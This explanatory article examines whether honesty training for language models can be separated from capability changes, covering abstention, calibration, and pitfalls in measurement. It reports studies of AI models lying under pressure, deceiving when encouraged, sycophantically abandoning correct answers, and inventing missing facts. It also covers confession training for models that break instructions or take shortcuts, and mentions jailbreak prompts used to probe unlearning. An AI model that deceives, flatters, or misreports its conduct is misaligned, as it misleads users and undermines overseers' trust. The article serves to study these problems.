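# Can honesty training be separated from changes in capability?

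## What is honesty training, and what would it mean to separate it from capability?

Honesty training is any training that aims to make a language model's statements match what the model holds to be true, including how sure it is. Developers use it to get reliable confidence estimates, to get "I don't know" instead of an invented answer, and to reduce lying. Capability is, in principle, a separate property: what a model can do when it tries and is prompted suitably. Capability can't be observed directly, so test scores are only evidence of it, and honesty training can change those scores.

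Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) report in *Alignment for Honesty* that the chat model LLaMA2-Chat-13B answered fewer trivia questions correctly after honesty training. They sampled several of the model's answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions. In one version of their method, they kept every correct answer as a training example and replaced every wrong one with an apology saying that the model could not answer. After this training, the model's accuracy on the TriviaQA quiz fell from 73.71% to 68.88%. On Non-AmbigQA, a second quiz that had supplied none of the training questions, its accuracy fell from 49.63% to 44.26%.

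The accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether the model lost some of its trivia or just stopped guessing. Yang and colleagues also counted how often the trained model declined a TriviaQA question that the original had answered correctly. It did so on 15.89% of such questions, or nearly 12% of the whole quiz. If nothing else had changed, accuracy would have dropped by nearly 12 points, but it dropped by fewer than 5. The difference of at least 7 points or so must come from correct answers to questions the original model got wrong, or from replies that apologised and then gave the right answer anyway, which the accuracy figure counts as correct.

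### How developers train a model

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labeled as true or false. A large model learns to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns, but when asked for a pet's birthday it can only produce a plausible date, because those dates follow no pattern.

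Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush, but Llama 3.1 405B Base then runs on into the governor of Florida, John McCain and scraps of what looks like web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops.

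Those later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It may also come from a program that checks the answer, such as the final number in a maths problem. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this last kind. Honesty training mostly uses the same methods with different examples or a different score.

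Lambert starts from the view that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, which researchers call elicitation. For the second version of its small OLMoE model, the Allen Institute for AI left most of the pretraining alone and reworked the post-training, and the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Lambert thinks this view probably holds only for lighter post-training recipes, since the largest developers now put far more computation into reinforcement learning. A model that scores three points higher after honesty training may therefore have learned something new, or it may be using an ability it already had.

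### What honesty training aims at

Yang and colleagues, drawing on the *Analects* of Confucius, define an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know. More broadly, they call a model honest when its output matches its internal knowledge, and truthful when its output matches the world. Their glossary gives the example of a model whose training text taught it that Abraham Lincoln was the first US president. If that model names Lincoln, its answer is honest but wrong, so it lowers the model's accuracy, which is the share of questions it answers correctly.

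Older work was looser about this. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) lists giving accurate information as the most basic part of honesty, then adds calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always gives its confidence as 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

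Abstention is the second target. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for a colleague's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Abstention training aims to teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. The hard part is deciding what the model knows. Yang and colleagues define honesty with a formula that takes this knowledge as an input. Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Let *k* be 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't. A response counts as honest when *k* × *c* = 1. A model therefore fails the test if it declines to answer when it knows the answer (false abstention) or guesses correctly when it doesn't.

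But no one can look up *k*. In one version of the method, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers and treated the question as known if at least one was correct. This makes the measure of honesty depend on correctness. The model that believes in President Lincoln says what it thinks, but it gets *c* = 0 and so counts as dishonest. Yang and colleagues were aware of the problem, and assumed that on general trivia a wrong answer is more likely to be made up than believed.

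They also left lying out of their study because, they said, models of the time rarely lied without special prompting or training. Lying is the third target, and it needs a different test. Suppose a model says, when asked plainly, that a drug causes drowsiness, but tells a customer that it doesn't when instructed to sell the drug. The model has lied, whether or not the drug causes drowsiness. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models under this kind of pressure, and argues that many existing honesty benchmarks actually measure accuracy. Training against lying can also target a model's reports about its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report when it has broken its instructions or taken a shortcut.

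A model can score high on accuracy and low on honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, gave GPT-5 the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14) of the models it covered. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. The models have different training histories, so the gap can't be attributed to any particular piece of training.

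### Three senses of "separable"

People who ask whether honesty training can leave capability alone may be asking any of these:

1. Separable in the objective: does the best possible solution of the training objective give up no accuracy?
2. Separable in training: does an actual training run leave the model's other skills unchanged?
3. Separable in measurement: can the tests tell a change in honesty from a change in capability?

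Honesty training can use the Brier score as its objective. This score is the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, the lowest possible, while stating 1.0 gives 0.30. Statisticians use the term "proper scoring rule" for a score that is best on average when stated confidence matches the true probability. As long as its answers stay fixed, a model can reach the best score by changing only its stated confidence, without losing any right answers.

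Confession training tries to achieve the same separation by adding a second output, the confession. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and that admitting misbehavior on the main task doesn't reduce the model's reward for that task. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers mixed this training into GPT-5's ordinary reinforcement learning about a quarter of the time.

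Rewards for abstention usually have no such property. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns half a point, the best policy is to decline whenever the chance of being right is below one half. This reward trains the model to give up some guesses that would have been right. Yang and colleagues' training examples have a similar effect. When four of ten sampled answers to a question are correct, the model is trained on four right answers and six apologies. A model that imitated these examples perfectly and always gave its most likely reply would probably apologise.

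A good training objective guarantees little about the result, because training changes the same parameters the model uses for everything else. One of Yang and colleagues' baselines shows this, although it wasn't honesty training. They fine-tuned the same model on the same 8,000 questions, but replaced the apology with the official answer wherever the model didn't know. A model that met this objective perfectly would get every question right, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.71% to 71.47%. On a set of easy questions, selected because the original model got all of them right, accuracy fell to 87.70%. Accuracy on a set chosen that way can only fall, and adding an instruction to the prompt was enough to lower it to 96.80%, but that is only 3.20 of the 12.30 points lost. They attribute the drop to the model learning to answer beyond its knowledge.

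Conversely, an objective can involve some loss of capability while the training causes little loss elsewhere. The model that learned to apologise gave fewer right answers on the quiz, as its training examples implied it would, but did about as well at other work. On requests such as summaries and creative writing, one automatic judge scored its helpfulness at 5.52 out of 10, down from 5.56 before the training, and another scored it at 8.56, down from 8.62.

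Even when nothing is wrong with the training, measurements can confuse honesty with capability. A difference in how often models decline to answer can look like a difference in knowledge. When OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a factual quiz, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and declined 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and declined 1%. Ability can also be mistaken for honesty. Askell and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their honesty tests were probably more correlated with capability than any of their other tests, because they didn't account for how much each model knew.

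A clear rise in an honesty score may have little to do with the honesty examples used in training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes Chinese models fine-tuned on conversations in which the assistant first answers dishonestly, then admits it when the user asks. As a control, models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples with no special connection to honesty, and this also produced high honesty scores. The effect mostly disappeared when DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rewrote the Alpaca answers. The original answers may have passed on different political values to the models.

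### Two opposed claims

One claim is that honesty training barely reduces a model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues call this a low "tax" and support it mainly with helpfulness scores. Another version of their method, in which the model states its confidence before answering, lowered TriviaQA accuracy by only 0.37 points and scored almost as well on honesty. OpenAI argues on theoretical grounds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, since a small model that knows no Māori can easily say so.

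More recently, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-14B using probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The model's honesty on MASK rose, while its scores on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions changed little. This shows that fine-tuning can produce a version with higher honesty on MASK and similar scores on these other tests. However, some of that similarity comes from selection, because the researchers chose their final version from those that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance.

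An "alignment tax" is capability lost because developers trained a model to behave well. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the term goes back to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. A related page, *Aligning adds time*, instead measures the tax in added development time, which it puts at 50% or two years, whichever is less.

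The opposite claim is that honesty training always changes capability, for better or worse. The basic argument is that honesty and capability depend on the same parameters, so a developer can't adjust honesty by itself. Training that improves capability does affect honesty, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The change in capability needn't be a loss. In a section titled "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", Askell and colleagues report that a long prompt showing a helpful, honest assistant made their small models worse at writing Python and their two largest ones better. This is weak evidence about training, because a prompt changes no parameters.

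The two claims can both be true when stated this way. One side can call a fall of 0.04 on a ten-point scale "nearly free", while the other counts it as a change. They disagree about whether the effect stays small under heavier training and on skills that nobody has tested. There is little public evidence on the largest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results.

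## How can a test mistake a change in honesty for a change in capability?

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, each with four options. It knows 60 of the answers and guesses at the other 40. One blind guess in four is right on average, so it gets 70. Further training could turn it into any of these models:

- Model A abstains on exactly the 40 questions it doesn't know.
- Model B abstains on those 40 and also on 12 questions it does know.
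- Model C has lost 12 of the answers. It knows 48 and abstains on the rest.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Forced-answer accuracy | Selective accuracy | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 40 |
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 70% | 100% | 60 |
| B | 48 | 0 | 52 | 70% | 100% | 48 |
| C | 48 | 0 | 52 | 61% | 100% | 48 |

Free-answer accuracy is the percentage of all questions a model gets right when it may abstain, so on a 100-question test it equals the number of correct answers. Forced-answer accuracy is the percentage it gets right when it must pick an option for every question. Selective accuracy is the percentage it gets right among the questions it chose to answer. The penalised score subtracts one point for each error.

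Model A scores 10 points lower than the original on free answers, although it has the same knowledge. B and C get the same scores on everything except forced answers. There, B guesses at 40 questions and gets about 10 right, for a total of 70, while C guesses at 52 and gets about 13 right, for a total of 61. The difference matters because B still has its knowledge, and a better prompt or a little more training might bring it out. Selective accuracy doesn't help distinguish the models, because a model that answered one easy question and declined the other 99 would also score 100%.

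### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most published tests report free-answer accuracy. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this is one reason models keep making things up. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then abstaining is never the best choice, because any guess might earn the point. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models end up guessing. The researchers found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and they suspected that it could also score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details.

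Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the price in the question. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right, and let each error cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

"I don't know" scores 0, so answering is better only if this expression is above 0. Multiplying it by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above *t* and abstain when it is below. The penalty for an error is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip), and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0 there is no penalty, as in an ordinary accuracy test.

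The table uses *t* = 0.5, which puts Model A ahead of the original. At *t* = 0.25, an error loses a third of a point and the two models tie at 60. They should tie, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. B and C tie at every value of *t* because neither makes any errors. With an error penalty, the test no longer punishes honest abstention, but it still can't distinguish false abstention from lost knowledge.

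Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because otherwise the ranking depends on an error penalty that the prompt doesn't mention. On SimpleQA, that penalty reverses the ranking of two models. By OpenAI's figures, o4-mini rarely declined to answer and got 75% of the questions wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. With no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. With one point off per error, they score −51 and −4. It's still unclear which model has more knowledge. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini, but it may have skipped the harder questions. Finding out would require making it answer the questions it declined.

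The same problem turns up in honesty training. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model on HotpotQA questions with Rewarding Doubt, a method that rewards a model when its stated confidence matches its correctness. The model's accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 24.6%, but it fell from 41.9% to 19.3% on NQ-Open, a test of search-engine questions, and from 37.5% to 17.6% on the similar MS MARCO. Yu and colleagues report that part of the drop came from abstentions, which the grader scored as wrong answers. The accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these abstentions from real forgetting.

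### Making the model answer

The most direct way to tell B from C is to forbid abstention. Research on unlearning, which tries to delete particular knowledge from a model, needs this test because a model that refuses to discuss someone may still contain the information. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, trained an image-and-text model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on facts about invented people and then tried to remove what it had learned about some of them. They tested several methods, including steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs so that it refuses. The steered model did well on tests that allowed refusal. When refusal was ruled out, it still picked the right option 45.83% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

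One part of Chen and colleagues' method teaches the model to decline, and another suppresses the answer. When they left out the suppression, the model still declined appropriately but got 50.00% right on the forced test, compared with 15.83% when they used both parts.

That second figure is below chance, which is about 25% and is what a model that has lost the answer should score. A model that scores far below chance may be avoiding the right option, in which case it still holds information about which option is right. Someone could then recover the answer by taking whichever option the model ranked last. Chen and colleagues tested for this, and the best rule of that kind scored 30.0%, which is consistent with chance. They also reworded the questions, used jailbreak prompts and began the model's reply with the right answer, but none of this brought the knowledge back. These checks are useful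 because a low forced score on one prompt doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Forcing a model to answer can also show whether it abstained on the questions it would have got wrong. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a question-answering system in which one part searches for documents and another either answers from them or abstains. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, the system got 10.94% right, compared with 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer. It had mostly abstained where it was weak, but about one in nine abstentions was on a question it could answer correctly. They also warn that too much abstention during training can do damage that remains after abstention is switched off, because the model gets less practice at answering from difficult evidence. That would be a real loss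 of capability, and forced-answer accuracy should fall too.

*CalibraRL* (2026) describes a check that doesn't force the model to answer. It samples several responses to each question, sets aside those that say "I don't know", and measures what share of the rest are right. For some questions the share was close to 100%, so any abstention there was probably unnecessary. But if every sample is an abstention, there are no answers to count and the question has to be dropped. Models B and C abstain on their 52 questions every time, so this check couldn't tell them apart.

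Forcing an answer often means changing the format of the question, which can change the score by itself. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of medical models against Australian clinical policy, replaced some free-text answers with lists of options, and one class of failures fell from 168 to 77. The models may have known those answers but worded them differently, or they may have found it easier to recognise an answer in a list. The data can't separate the two explanations. The new format also raised the chance of guessing a converted item correctly from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. A forced score after honesty training is therefore informative only when compared with the original model's forced score in the same format.

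### Answers that the grader can't read

Programs that grade answers usually look for them in a fixed place, such as a box or a final line. Honesty training tends to change what a model writes around its answer, for instance by adding a confidence figure or an apology, which can easily keep the program from finding the answer.

*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, before any fine-tuning, scored 0 out of 200 on a test that mostly required a final line beginning "ANSWER". Spot checks showed that the model reasoned its way to correct answers but didn't write that line. Any training that taught it to write the line would have appeared to greatly improve its skill.

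Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, analyzed a gain of about 35 points on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. After reinforcement learning, their model put its final answer in a box 91.6% of the time, up from 55.2%. Its accuracy on the boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The increase in boxed answers accounts for 95.2% of the gain. They didn't regrade the unboxed answers, some of which may have been wrong, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from better math. Honesty training that made a model box fewer answers would lower its score in the same way, even if the model were no worse at math.

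Even a consistent drop in test scores can come from the answer format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions showed a loss on commonsense questions, of 3.0 points, which they took for forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

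Some drops in test scores reflect a real loss of capability. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares seven coding models with their fine-tuned versions on 7,539 examples. The share solved fell from 52.4% to 43.1% after fine-tuning. Formatting and parsing errors explain 47.2% of the cases that got worse, and most of the rest were mistakes in the code itself.

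The error rate also varies too much for a standard correction. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching grader couldn't parse 47.4% of Llama-3 3B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, but only 5.2% of the same model's answers on an easy science test. Parsing errors affect stronger models too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest built on linguistics olympiad puzzles, better parsing alone raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

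Many developers now use a language model as the grader, which handles odd formatting better but makes other errors. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on tasks such as multiple-choice science and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. The training made some models so prone to one-letter answers that they gave them to the harmful requests too. Llama Guard, Meta's model for flagging unsafe text, marked many of these replies as unsafe, so it counted incoherence as a loss of safety. An honesty judge could similarly score a garbled reply as an abstention or a lie.

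Judges can also react to things the model didn't write. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's work, a software bug left a stray marker in front of one model's answers, and a grammar judge failed them for it. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss into a gain. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong but confident answers. This bias bears directly on honesty because it favours models that guess.

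### Noise, averages and selection

Luck matters on a test as small as the one in the table. Model B's score has a standard deviation of 2.7 points from its 40 forced guesses, and Model C's has a standard deviation of 3.1 points from its 52. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the 9-point gap is only about two standard deviations. With 1,000 questions of the same mix, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 1.3 points.

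Adding test questions doesn't reduce noise from the training run itself. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets some starting values and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of the data or training recipe they had been trying to interpret. Formatting was also involved, since the low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

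Another of their examples is closer to honesty. One part of their test has logic puzzles whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". Changing the seed cut the share of true statements that one model identified from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model shifted toward answering "unknown". Someone training that model to admit ignorance would probably have credited the training with the shift.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that reliably detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They base this on three runs of one model, so the numbers are rough. Still, a single pair of runs provides very little evidence about a loss of two or three points.

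Averages can hide losses large enough to matter. Raj and colleagues compared two versions of their model, one with extra training in Indian languages, and the average scores were nearly equal. The version with the extra training scored 2.0 points higher on MATH, but 9.0 and 10.4 points lower on two harder competitions, AIME and HMMT. (AIME has only 30 questions a year, so 9 points is fewer than three questions.) It also scored 13.1 points lower on a coding test. Results from honesty training need a similar breakdown by difficulty, because a model is least certain on hard questions and will mostly abstain on those, so a test full of easy questions can miss the whole effect.

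A combined score can also hide a loss of honesty. When a model may decline to answer, its score depends on how often its answers are right and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measures these separately. Training for accuracy consistently made models right more often, but its effect on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones varied. The combined score improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure, and in some cases the gain in accuracy outweighed worse self-assessment. Someone who saw only the combined score might wrongly conclude that such a model's self-assessment had improved.

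Developers save many versions of a model during training and then choose one. If they choose a version because it kept its scores, those same scores are poor evidence that the training was harmless. The probe-guided training of Qwen3-14B has this weakness because of its 95% cut-off. Random error in the scores makes the problem worse. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error of about 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average.

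The point at which training stops can change a study's conclusion, even if nobody picks the best-scoring version of the model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their models after each of five passes through the training data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported damage that a longer study might not have found. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the stopping rule in advance and reporting scores on questions that weren't used to decide when to stop.

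### What to compare with

Almost any further training changes a model somewhat. If researchers compare an honesty-trained model only with the untouched original, they attribute all of that change to honesty. On TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues' apology-trained model scored 4.83 points lower than the original, but only 2.59 points lower than the version they trained on official answers. The smaller gap suggests that a good part of the loss might come from fine-tuning on those questions in itself, though the version trained on official answers isn't a neutral control, since its training may also have done harm.

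Control runs often give unwelcome results. Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected 15,607 training examples for the quality of their reasoning and predicted that these would beat a random selection of the same size by more than 2 points. Training on the selected examples gave a score of 69.5, and training on the random ones gave 69.0. Another control did support what they had hoped to find. They used reinforcement learning to repair the answer format and also ran a version with random rewards. The share of answers in the wrong form fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards and stayed flat with random ones, which is good evidence that the reward itself caused the improvement.

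The same idea applies to methods that alter a model's internal activity without training it. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) compares pushing that activity in a direction meant to cause abstention with pushing it equally hard in a random direction. It also counts every invalid output as a failure, so a model broken by the push doesn't get credit for honesty. But each rate comes from 100 examples, so a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

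A comparison that isolates the effect of honesty training would look something like this:

1. Start two sets of training runs from the same model, with the same questions, the same number of steps and the same output format. One set rewards accurate confidence or justified abstention. In the other, that part of the reward is missing or random.
2. Run each version with several seeds, and decide beforehand which checkpoint to test.
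3. Give every model, including the original, the same questions twice: once with abstention allowed and the penalty stated, and once with abstention forbidden.
4. Grade the answers with a parser that tolerates odd formatting, and check a sample by hand.
5. Report easy and hard questions separately, and add tests of skills that the training didn't touch.

If free-answer accuracy falls while forced-answer accuracy matches the control runs, the training has changed when the model answers and left its knowledge in place, as with Models A and B. If forced-answer accuracy also falls below the control, the model has either lost knowledge or can no longer produce it on request. Telling these apart requires further attempts to elicit the answers. The main obstacle is the number of training runs needed. At the noise level Kirouane and Petrocheilos found, detecting a 6-point effect would take more than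 20 runs, and the loss Yang and colleagues measured on TriviaQA was smaller than 6 points.

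## Do models become more honest as they become more capable?

Researchers have compared dozens of finished models, which requires no training runs. More capable models are right more often, but they don't reliably lie less or abstain better. Fewer studies follow a single model through further training, and their results are more worrying because teaching a model to reason, or to answer questions in one field, has often made it worse at saying that it doesn't know.

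### How MASK separates lying from error

Ren and colleagues built MASK around factual claims with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each claim, people wrote a prompt that gives a model some reason to state a falsehood, for instance because it is drafting a press statement. The test then has three steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims it also answers two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, it counts as having no belief.
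3. A second language model works out which version of the claim each response asserts, and a program compares them.

A response that contradicts the model's belief is a lie. Evasive responses and cases where the model has no belief don't count as lies, and the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Accuracy measures whether the belief matches the truth, regardless of what the model said under pressure.

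Hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic results 86.4% of the time. After removing the pressure, Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied. Its replies matched the test result in 83.6% of the clear cases.

The models that Ren and colleagues list lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. For 27 models, they compared accuracy and honesty scores with the amount of computation used in training. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with training computation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

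Some of that negative trend probably comes from the scoring. The test counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief about the claim, and larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Suppose two models each lie on half of the claims they have a belief about. The small model has beliefs on 60% of the claims, so it lies on 30% and scores 70%. The large one has beliefs on 90%, so it lies on 45% and scores 55%. The large model looks more dishonest, although both lie equally often when they have a belief. When Ren and colleagues tried other versions of the metric, the correlations were slightly weaker but still negative. They say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

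A different objection concerns what counts as lying. Responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue that covered MASK, one reader suggested that more capable models may simply be better at playing whatever role the prompt implies. The test's design gives this some support. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a page by the company that helped build the test, 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and around half in the disinformation category, directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs. On those prompts, a model that follows instructions better will lie more. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction, so the resulting text could still deceive somebody, but a high lie rate may reflect obedience more than any wish to mislead.

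### What comparisons between models can show

In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the same research group had already looked for this kind of overlap in other safety tests. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, a weighted combination of its results on 12 benchmarks. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case 70.8%. They then checked how well the capability score predicted each safety score.

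Truthfulness scores were strongly correlated with capability, calibration scores were only weakly correlated, and scores on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were negatively correlated. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and MT-Bench, which tests how well chat answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with the capability score. When a "safety" score is highly correlated with capability, a developer could improve it by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety.

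Measured honesty can rise, stay flat or fall as capability increases, depending on the test. The trend can even reverse on a single test. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often, but even larger models have since done better.

Sycophancy results also require careful interpretation. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 gave up correct answers under pressure 18.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 already had a 92.5% tendency to accept statements as true, so it had little room to become more agreeable. Across the study's six models, the correlation between that starting tendency and giving in was only −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample.

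Results from newer models weaken the MASK trend. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking has an honesty score of 95.3%, compared with 72.3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 42.6% for Mistral Medium 3. Claude Opus 4, which is larger than Sonnet 4, scores 87.9% with extended thinking. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists a score of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and around 45% for the other models in its comparison.

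*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent project, describes full runs on seven newer models. Accuracy still rises with training computation, and most of the seven still fit the trend of honesty falling as computation rises. But two are much more honest than the trend predicts and are also at or near the top for accuracy, so high capability and high honesty on this test can go together. However, the people who wrote the pressure prompts tested them on seven older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models. Prompts chosen because they worked on those models may put less pressure on newer ones.

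Developers' choices in post-training probably explain much of the spread in honesty between models. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, compares behavior under neutral conditions with behavior under conditions that encourage deception. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar rates of deception despite different capability scores. When encouraged to deceive on coding tasks, Claude models did so more than GPT models of similar coding ability. The relation between capability and deception also depended on the task. Under encouragement, more capable models generally deceived less when using tools, but had a weak tendency to deceive more when coding.

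None of these comparisons measures the effect of honesty training on a model. Suppose the training lowers every model's accuracy by 5 points, and the developers of the largest models use the most of it. The largest models will still be more accurate because of their size, so honesty and accuracy will rise together despite the loss. If only the developers of small models use honesty training, the correlation will be negative even if the training doesn't reduce accuracy. To measure the effect, a researcher needs to compare the same model with and without the training.

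In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used one recipe to train various faults out of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured how much computation this took. For false answers, the computation needed was proportional to *N* to the power −0.05, where *N* is the number of parameters. The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so this implies it needs about a fifth less computation. For sycophancy, the exponent was 0.89, which implies about 80 times more, but that estimate was too uncertain to classify. The false-answer result held up on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the computation needed started to rise among the larger Qwen2.5 models, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems. The experiment measures the computation needed to correct a model, and a model that needs little may still lose other skills in the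 process.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that further training could harm honesty. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. Researchers have since found that RLVR can also push a model's confidence above its accuracy, and several teams have studied how reasoning training affects abstention.

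*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Abstaining is defined broadly, so pointing out what is missing is enough. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at almost the same rate. DeclineCraft, a newer test, also found that neither size nor release date predicts abstention.

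To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were made from. The reasoning models were a DeepSeek R1 model based on Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. They were more accurate on reasoning tests but abstained 24% less on average. They got worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the problem.

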